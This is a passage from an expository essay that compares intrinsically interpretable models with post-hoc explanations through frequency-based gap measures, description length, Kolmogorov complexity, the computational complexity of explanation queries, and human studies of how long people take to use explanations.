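Here $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$. Grainy maps have a higher expected frequency than smooth ones.

Many methods produce smoother maps by implicitly replacing the network $f$ with a smoother surrogate $\tilde f$. SmoothGrad's averaging, for instance, amounts to taking the gradient of a blurred network. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the total squared difference between the two gradients:

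$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2 \, dx.$$

The surrogate is usually implicit, so they can't compute this directly. They use ΔEF, the change in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the explanation, as a proxy.

The hidden units of most image networks replace negative values with zero, which gives each unit's response a sharp corner. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained a second network with rounded corners and stopped training at a similar accuracy. The figures below are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

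| Method | EF, ordinary network | ΔEF, ordinary network | EF, rounded network | ΔEF, rounded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The plain gradient of the rounded network is simpler than any of these explanations of the ordinary network, and its gap is zero. Changing the network's design worked better than smoothing the explanation afterwards.

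Mehrpanah and colleagues say that the gap, ΔEF, informally reflects "the degree of engineering involved in creating a surrogate", and they cite the spread of values as a reason to replace the two exclusive categories with a continuous range. The values do vary continuously, but they measure how much a method changed the texture of the map, not how much engineering went into the method. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both average the gradient over many altered images, yet SmoothGrad's gap is about 15 times as large.

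ΔEF can also miss serious errors. Shifting or rotating a map leaves its expected frequency unchanged, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, so a map that highlights the wrong corner of a photograph could have a ΔEF of zero.

The evidence also doesn't compare the two families, because both networks in the table are black boxes and the rounded one only has smoother gradients. The plain gradient has a gap of zero because the definition makes it the standard of faithfulness, but computing it doesn't make a deep network intrinsically interpretable. The measure could rank gradient maps from networks designed for interpretability alongside these, but it can't rank a decision tree, which has no useful gradient. The measure also depends on the architecture and the dataset, so Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend it mainly for comparing methods applied to the same network.

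### Description length

Explanations made of leaves, weights or rules could be compared by counting the bits needed to write them down. Suppose the bank records 16 features, so that naming one takes 4 bits. If each test in a tree also picks one of 16 thresholds, which takes another 4 bits, a full tree of depth 3 needs 7 × 8 bits for its tests and 8 bits for the decisions at its leaves, or 64 bits in total. A linear model with three features and a constant needs 12 bits to name the features and, at 16 bits per number, 64 bits for its four numbers. That totals 76 bits, so the tree is simpler by this measure.

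Description length can rank any two explanations that someone can write down, but the ranking depends on the language chosen. If each threshold and each number in the linear model takes only 8 bits, the tree takes 92 bits and the linear model 44, and neither this convention nor the earlier one is wrong.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use description length to compare explanations of neural networks. They describe a spectrum with intrinsically interpretable models at one end and post-hoc explanations at the other. Mechanistic interpretability falls in between because it examines a network's internal workings without requiring a special design. Their starting point is the principle of minimum description length, which in this setting reads

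$$L(\text{model}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{model} \mid \text{explanation}).$$

The last term is the cost of correcting the explanation wherever it differs from the model.

This measures complexity and fidelity in the same unit, as an example with surrogate trees shows. If the network only approves or refuses applicants, the bank can correct a surrogate by listing the applicants on whom it disagrees with the network. In the first of the two languages above, the approximate lengths in bits are as follows.

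| Surrogate tree | Errors | Cost of the tree | Cost of corrections, 1,000 applicants | Total | Total for 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 leaves | 6% | 64 | 323 | 387 | 32,800 |
| 32 leaves | 1% | 280 | 78 | 358 | 8,350 |
| 64 leaves | none | 568 | 0 | 568 | 568 |

For 1,000 applicants, the tree with 32 leaves gives the shortest total description, but for 100,000 applicants the exact tree does. The balance between simplicity and fidelity therefore depends on how many cases the explanation has to cover. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this problem by asking users to set a limit on the error and then looking for the simplest explanation within that limit, instead of adding the two terms.

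They also require every part of an explanation to match the corresponding part of the model to within that limit. A surrogate that matches all the model's outputs but computes them by different steps would fail. Decision trees and linear models can pass without further work because people already understand what each of their parts means. The framework can therefore place post-hoc explanations and intrinsically interpretable models on one scale.

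The scale has an objective part, representation complexity, and a subjective part, interpretation complexity. Representation complexity is how much description a model's components and their connections need. Interpretation complexity is how hard it is to relate those components to ideas the reader has. For example, the short formula that computed the bank's score from two of a network's 300 unnamed text features has very low representation complexity but high interpretation complexity, because nobody knows what the two features mean. A version with 40 named features would take longer to write down but might still be the better explanation.

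Gauderis and colleagues state that compressing a model's description makes the explanation more concise overall only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. They prove that the sum of the two complexities is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, so reducing the sum is a sensible aim. Representation complexity depends only on the model, but interpretation complexity also depends on the reader's knowledge, and the paper concentrates on reducing the former. If people disagreed about the two families because of interpretation complexity, they could use the framework to identify the source of their disagreement but not yet to measure it.

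### Which description should be short?

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) agree that interpretability calls for short descriptions, but ask what kind of description should be short. They split the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. Training favours splits in which only a few pieces matter for any given text.

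Shortening the explanation of what a model does with one text can lengthen the explanation of the whole model. Suppose we describe the model using 1,024 pieces, so naming one takes 10 bits. If ten pieces matter for one text, naming them takes 100 bits. With about a million pieces, naming one takes 20 bits, but perhaps only four matter, for a total of 80 bits. The explanation for this text is now shorter, but the catalogue of pieces is about a thousand times as long. Bushnaq and colleagues aim for short explanations of what the model does with individual texts that can be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

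To check that the other pieces don't matter, Bushnaq and colleagues switch them off, wholly or partly, in whatever combination a search algorithm finds most damaging. The effect on the model's predictions, measured on a scale where zero means no change, was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Switching off a carefully chosen combination of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the output drastically. They would like the method to be more robust, but they argue that leaving out pieces that matter only in extremely rare cases is usually worth the loss in faithfulness.

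They propose that future versions let users choose how many pieces to include, so that accounts could range from short, simplified ones to complete ones that fully recover the model's performance. These accounts would form a continuum in complexity and fidelity, but they would all have the same source, because every piece is part of the network's own weights. The complete account would still be as hard to read as the network.

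### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses the most general form of description length, Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(g)$ of a function $g$ is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes $g$ on a fixed universal computer. Changing the computer, and so the language the program is written in, changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. The constant hardly matters for a function that needs millions of bits, but it could be larger than the whole explanation for a tree that takes 64 bits. The choice of language therefore matters most for explanations short enough to read.

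The complexity gap theorem concerns a model $f$ and an explanation $g$ that gives an output for every input $f$ accepts. It states that

$$\text{if } K(g) < K(f) - c, \text{ then } f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the universal computer. To see why, suppose that $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. They would then be the same function, and the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. So $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption.

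This theorem makes precise Rudin's claim that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. It doesn't apply to counterfactuals, SEV explanations or lists of attributions, because these don't give an output for every input. It concerns the function a model computes, not the length of the model's code. The network with 20,002 hidden units has a very long list of weights but computes a simple linear score, so the function's Kolmogorov complexity is low and the theorem allows an exact linear surrogate.

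No program can compute $K$ for every function. The bank can show that its network's function is simple by finding a short program for it, but if it finds none, one may still exist. So in practice, nobody can use the theorem to show that a particular large network has no exact short explanation.

The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement, which might concern an applicant who could never exist. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on Rao's paper, gives the example of a model for retinal scans that differs from its explanation only for physically impossible combinations of measurements. The explanation would be correct for every real patient, at least until a new scanner or a different group of patients changed the inputs.

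Rao also tries to show that some explanations must be wrong often. Suppose a table assigns a yes or a no at random to each of $2^n$ possible inputs. According to Rao, almost every such table is so irregular that any explanation more than about $n$ bits shorter than the table is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because with ten yes-or-no features the table has 1,024 entries, and an explanation that stores all but the last 20 and answers "no" for those is about 20 bits shorter but wrong for at most 2 percent of the inputs. Rao's counting argument does work for large tables if the explanation is at most roughly 18 percent as long as the table.

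The corrected result matters for the two views because the error for a random table shrinks steadily as the explanation grows and reaches zero without a jump. For other functions, whether there is a jump can depend on how we measure complexity. Suppose a network refuses an applicant whenever the number of warning signs, out of ten, is odd. A surrogate tree of depth 9 leaves at least one sign unchecked on every path, so it matches the network for exactly half of the 1,024 possible combinations. A full tree of depth 10 matches it for all of them. Fidelity therefore jumps from 50 to 100 percent in the last step if we measure complexity by depth. There is no jump if we count leaves, because when we add tests one at a time to the full tree of depth 9, each new leaf raises fidelity by only about 0.1 percentage points.

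## How much work does it take to use an explanation?

A short explanation can still take a lot of work to use. The rule that refuses applicants with an odd number of warning signs fits in one sentence, but a reader has to check all ten signs to apply it. Because description length doesn't measure this effort, some researchers study how many steps a computer needs to answer questions about a model's decisions, and others time people as they use explanations.

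### Questions for a computer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare whole classes of models, such as all decision trees or all neural networks. They choose a question about a single decision and ask how quickly the work of answering it grows with the size of the model. They call one class of models more interpretable than another, for that question, if the problem of answering it for the first class belongs to a strictly easier complexity class. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume all features and decisions are yes-or-no.

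One of their questions asks for the smallest change that flips a decision. For a model $f$ and an applicant $x$, the answer is

$$\min_{z}\; d(x,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ counts the features in which $x$ and $z$ differ. Another asks for the smallest sufficient set, meaning the fewest features that fix the decision whatever values the other features take.

Suppose a linear model gives 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1 points for five warning signs, and the bank refuses anyone with 8 points or more. An applicant with the first three signs has 16 points. Removing the 7-point sign leaves 9, so the bank still refuses, but removing the 5-point sign as well leaves 4. The smallest change that reverses the decision therefore removes two signs. The same two signs are also a smallest sufficient set for refusal, because together they give 12 points and no single sign reaches 8. A program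 can find both the change and the set by sorting the signs by points and working down the list, which is quick even with thousands of features.

To find the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision tree's decision, a program can work up from the leaves and record at each test the fewest changes needed to reach the other decision. For a neural network, it's easy to check a proposed change by running the network, but no known method can quickly rule out every smaller change.

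| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Polynomial | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is a given set of features sufficient? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the rest lead to approval? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

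"Polynomial" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. coNP-complete problems are the hardest whose counterexamples it can check quickly. A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem has many candidate solutions, and even checking one is hard. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions, and most researchers believe they are harder still.

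Trees do better than neural networks on all four questions in the table, and linear models do better on three and tie on the fourth. This agrees with the common belief that both are easier to interpret than networks.

### Why linear models and trees have no clear order

Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder for trees than for linear models. Suppose a tree refuses anyone with both late payments and high debts, and also anyone who has been bankrupt. For an applicant with all three problems, late payments and high debts form an irreducible sufficient set, since neither is enough alone. But bankruptcy is sufficient by itself, so it is the smallest set. A program that drops unnecessary features one at a time will find the larger set if it drops bankruptcy first. Finding an irreducible set in a tree takes polynomial time, but Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one is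 NP-complete.

Counting is easier with a tree than with a linear model. If an application is half complete, the bank may want to know what share of the possible completions would lead to approval. A leaf three further yes-or-no tests down the tree covers an eighth of them, so a program can add up the shares of the leaves marked "approve". With a linear model, a program has to count the combinations of points that stay below a limit, which is #P-complete.

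The disadvantage of linear models depends partly on how precise the weights and the count must be. If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a program can count the combinations in polynomial time. With other weights, it can still quickly get a close approximation, which is impossible for neural networks under standard assumptions. Barceló and colleagues conclude that neither linear models nor trees rank above the other overall, since each question gives a definite ranking but the rankings conflict. Räz also found no clear order for many pairs of models, but in that case the reason was that there was no agreed way to weigh different kinds of complexity.

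### Why shallow networks rank above deep ones

The table groups all neural networks together because the questions are hard even for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues separate shallow networks from deep ones using parameterised complexity, which studies how strongly one quantity, assumed to be small, affects the running time.

Here the small quantity is $k$, the number of features that may change. A program can always try every set of $k$ features, but when $k$ is 3, there are 161,700 sets for 100 features and about 167 billion for 10,000. Some problems have faster algorithms whose running time is something like $2^k$ times the size of the input, so it grows exponentially only with $k$. Other problems probably have no such algorithm, and theorists sort these into levels of difficulty.

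The levels here come from circuits of majority gates, each of which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Roughly, a circuit at a higher level needs more majority gates in sequence. Layers of a neural network can imitate these gates, so a deeper network can express conditions from higher levels. Barceló and colleagues prove that for networks with $3t+3$ layers, finding the smallest change is at least as hard as level $t$ and no harder than level $3t+7$.

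For networks with 6 layers ($t = 1$), the problem is therefore no harder than level 10, while for networks with 36 layers ($t = 11$) it is at least as hard as level 11. If the levels really differ, 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 36-layer networks, which are more interpretable than 126-layer networks. The theorem doesn't establish a difference between 6-layer and 10-layer networks. It also covers only the smallest-change question and networks whose weights have limited precision.

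### Questions about the whole model

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extend the approach from single decisions to whole models. They call a set of features globally sufficient if those features alone settle the decision for every possible applicant.

A single decision can have many smallest sufficient sets. If a bank refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 warning signs, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 such sets, one for each way of choosing 10 signs. But Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one irreducible globally sufficient set, which contains exactly the features that can ever make a difference. A program can find it by dropping unnecessary features in any order. For trees, this makes the global question polynomial even though the local one is NP-complete. The global question is also easier than the local one for neural networks, where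 it is coNP-complete.

Linear models show the opposite pattern. Suppose three warning signs count for 10 points each and a fourth for 1 point, and the bank refuses anyone with at least 20 points. The fourth sign could matter only if the others added up to 19, which is impossible. Someone reading the weights could easily assume that this sign sometimes affects a decision. With hundreds of different weights, a program would have to check whether any combination falls just short of the limit, and that makes the global question coNP-complete.

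Global sufficiency is so strict that the set often includes almost every feature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore studies a looser version, in which fixing the chosen features only has to preserve the decision with a certain average probability. If the applicants come from a fixed dataset, a program can find an irreducible set of this kind in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. The corresponding problem for a single decision is NP-hard even for trees.

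The local question is harder because fixing another feature can make a decision less certain. Suppose a bank refuses 90 percent of all applicants but only half of those with a steady job. For a refused applicant with a steady job, fixing that feature lowers the probability of refusal from 90 to 50 percent. But averaged over all applicants, fixing more features never lowers the probability of getting the same decision, so the program can safely drop features one by one. Trees therefore have no advantage over networks in complexity class for this global question.

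### Ensembles and additive models

People often regard a single decision tree as readable and an ensemble, in which hundreds of trees vote, as a black box. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, confirm that explaining an ensemble of trees is harder than explaining one tree for all the questions they study. These ensembles remain hard to explain even if every tree has a small fixed size.

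Using fewer trees helps because a program can then go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while a hundred trees with eight leaves each have about $2 \times 10^{90}$. For any fixed number of trees, most of the questions therefore take polynomial time. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient set, which is already hard for a single tree. So Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. That is good advice when a program computes the explanations, but a person reading the trees may still struggle with three hundred leaves.

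With just two linear models, it can be hard to work out how an applicant could get approved. Suppose one model requires at least 500 points, the other requires at most 500, and the bank approves only applicants who satisfy both. An applicant then needs exactly 500 points, and finding a change that achieves this can mean solving the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Yet each model is easy to read, and a reader can state the combined rule in one sentence.

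The work needed to use an explanation also varies among additive models, even when their plots might look almost the same to a reader. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that it depends on how the model represents its curves. If the curves are splines, which consist of smooth polynomial pieces, a program can compute their highest and lowest points and find the smallest change in polynomial time. If a neural network computes each curve, even locating these points can be very hard, and the smallest-change question becomes NP-complete. The difference disappears if each feature has only a few possible values, such as ten income bands, because the program can try them all.

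The amount of computation can also depend on whether the bank wants to explain a score or a decision. For an additive model made of splines with independent features, Shapley values for the score take polynomial time to compute. Computing them for the decision to approve or refuse is #P-complete, even though the decision only applies a cutoff to the score.

### Unproved assumptions behind the rankings

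The rankings depend on the unproven assumption that P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP. If P equalled NP, all three classes of models would tie on the first three questions in the table, because each question would take polynomial time. Some comparisons need a further assumption. For example, trees rank above networks on the smallest sufficient set only if NP also differs from $\Sigma_2^p$.

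None of these rankings relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. This running time can still grow faster than any polynomial, so P may still differ from NP.

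Bassan and colleagues' finer results on tree ensembles assume that the problems that seem to have no algorithm whose running time explodes only with $k$ really have none. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that if this assumption were false, the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be false too, so anyone who believed the hypothesis had a reason to accept the assumption. The refutation removes that reason, but the assumption may still be true. The ranking of shallow above deep networks needs another unproved assumption, that the levels of majority circuits are distinct.

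Bassan and colleagues describe ensembles as exponentially less interpretable than the models they combine, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP supports. If P differs from NP, the hard problems have no polynomial algorithm, but they could still have one that takes about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, which is far less than exponential. The rankings depend only on there being no polynomial algorithm.

The refutation changes nothing in practice for a bank. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input with that many.

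### Do complexity classes separate the two families?

Complexity classes have sharp boundaries, but they sort models by form, regardless of where an explanation came from, so they don't provide the gap that a difference in kind would predict. The same question takes as much computation to answer for a tree trained on repayment records as for an identical surrogate trained on a network's outputs. Barceló and colleagues describe all their questions as post-hoc, because a program answers them after training for every type of model.

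Interpretable models also differ from one another in how hard it is to answer questions about them. Some questions are easier to answer for linear models than for trees, and others are easier for trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that, for decision lists, finding out whether any change to the input would reverse a prediction can be NP-complete.

A complexity class describes how much computation the worst cases in a family of models require as the models grow, so it may reveal little about a particular model. A network with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, and a program can answer every question in the table by trying them all. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on worst cases is a limitation, and they don't claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability.

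Where an explanation comes from can still affect how much work it takes to check. Suppose a surrogate tree for a neural network refuses every applicant with late payments and high debts. A program can quickly confirm that these two conditions are sufficient for a refusal by the tree, but confirming the same for the network is coNP-complete. Testing a suggested change takes only one run of the network. A bank that uses the tree to make its decisions doesn't need to check the network at all. These checks may take little computation for a small network, so the extra work is also a matter of degree.

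### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how long people take to use sets of if-then rules. They told participants that a machine-learning system was recommending either meals or medicines for aliens. They chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

One experiment varied the number of rules and the length of their conclusions. Another varied the number of new concepts, such as a combination of symptoms that the rules used repeatedly. A third varied how often the same conditions appeared. The researchers ran each experiment in two versions, one about meals and one about medicines, and recruited 150 people online for each version. They analysed data from 367 of these 900 people and excluded the rest, mainly for failing the practice questions.

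The table gives the estimated extra time per question, for participants who answered correctly.

| Addition to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Only the effect of new concepts was clearly significant for both meals and medicines. The effects of length were significant for one of the two, but the paper is inconsistent about which. According to its text it was the meals, but according to its p-values it was the medicines. Repetition had no significant effect for either. An explanation with four more concepts would take about 24 seconds longer to use, compared with 4 to 5 seconds for four more lines.

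Lage and colleagues found that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined on a separate line than when the rules spelled it out each time. They had expected the separate definitions to help, and suggest that these may have made the rules harder to scan. Defining a concept once can shorten the description if the rules use it often, so the shortest description isn't always the quickest to use.

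None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder explanations by taking more time. The same explanations might still cause mistakes under time pressure.

Participants also had to say whether changing one fact about an alien would affect its satisfaction with a recommendation. In the experiment on length, answering took 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and people made more errors. A computer can answer such a question by running the model twice. The number of steps a computer needs is therefore a poor guide to what people find difficult.

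Longer explanations can help people understand a system better. Lage and colleagues cite a study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of a recommendation system's reasoning an explanation covered. More complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of how the system worked.

### Length and visibility

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict house prices with the help of a model. They varied the number of features in the model and whether participants could see its internals. They then measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how far they departed from its advice and whether they noticed its errors. Lage and colleagues report that, in an early version of the work, people found it harder to predict a model's output when the explanation was longer or the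 model was hidden, even after seeing many examples.

Both size and visibility therefore seem to matter. The comparison shows what people lose when they can't see how a model works, but not whether explaining the model afterwards with a surrogate could make up for the loss.

*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) compares the effects of length and partial opacity more directly. A PIE model adds readable contributions from single features (the pie) to a black-box contribution from their interactions (the crust). In a survey on how easy several models were to understand, participants rated a PIE model with six readable contributions and a 10 percent crust as easier than a fully readable linear model with 14 features. The ratings fell when the crust grew to 40 percent.

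These ratings suggest that people will accept a small unexplained part in return for a shorter explanation. They don't show that participants understood the PIE model better, because someone can find six contributions easy to read and still know little about what happens in the crust.

### Comparisons between the two families

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues of models for real policy problems. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. This counts against the idea that people always get more from an interpretable model than from an explained black box. But an explanation's origin could still matter. If the post-hoc explanations were shorter, for instance, that could have offset a disadvantage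 of coming from a second model.

A 2025 study of hospital admissions, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, included interviews with two clinicians, who thought aloud while examining explanations of predictions. On average, both spent over 30 seconds on each explanation from AraucanaXAI, which fits a decision tree to cases near the patient. They spent 20 to 30 seconds on those from a Bayesian network, a model of how the variables depend on one another, and 17 seconds on SHAP values. The Bayesian network, which is intrinsically interpretable, thus fell between the two post-hoc methods. With only two clinicians, this result is only illustrative. Clinicians may also spend longer on an explanation because it is more interesting, not because it is harder to use.

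None of these results isolates the effect of an explanation's origin. Doing so would require comparing explanations that differ in origin but have the same complexity and fidelity. Lage and colleagues controlled complexity carefully, but they wrote all the rules by hand and presented them as the system's own reasoning, so they had no surrogates to compare. In the PIE survey, the hidden share and the number of features varied. The clinicians saw explanations that differed in form as well as origin. In Plumb and colleagues' house price study, both explanations came from surrogates, and only their fidelity differed.

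A better experiment could show all participants the same decision tree. The researchers would tell one group that the tree makes the decisions, and tell each of the other groups that it is a surrogate with a fidelity of 90, 95, 99 or 100 percent. Participants would then predict the decisions of whichever model makes them. The researchers could also measure how many practice cases people need to learn a model and how well they remember it, as *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* does for three readable models.

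As the surrogate's fidelity approached 100 percent, the groups' predictions should become equally accurate, because the same tree would give the right answer in nearly every case. If people still did worse with an exact surrogate, the cause would have to be their beliefs about it, such as that they shouldn't rely on an approximation. A difference that didn't depend on belief could appear only in other tasks. For example, people might have to predict what happens when an engineer alters part of the model, which even an exact surrogate may not reveal.
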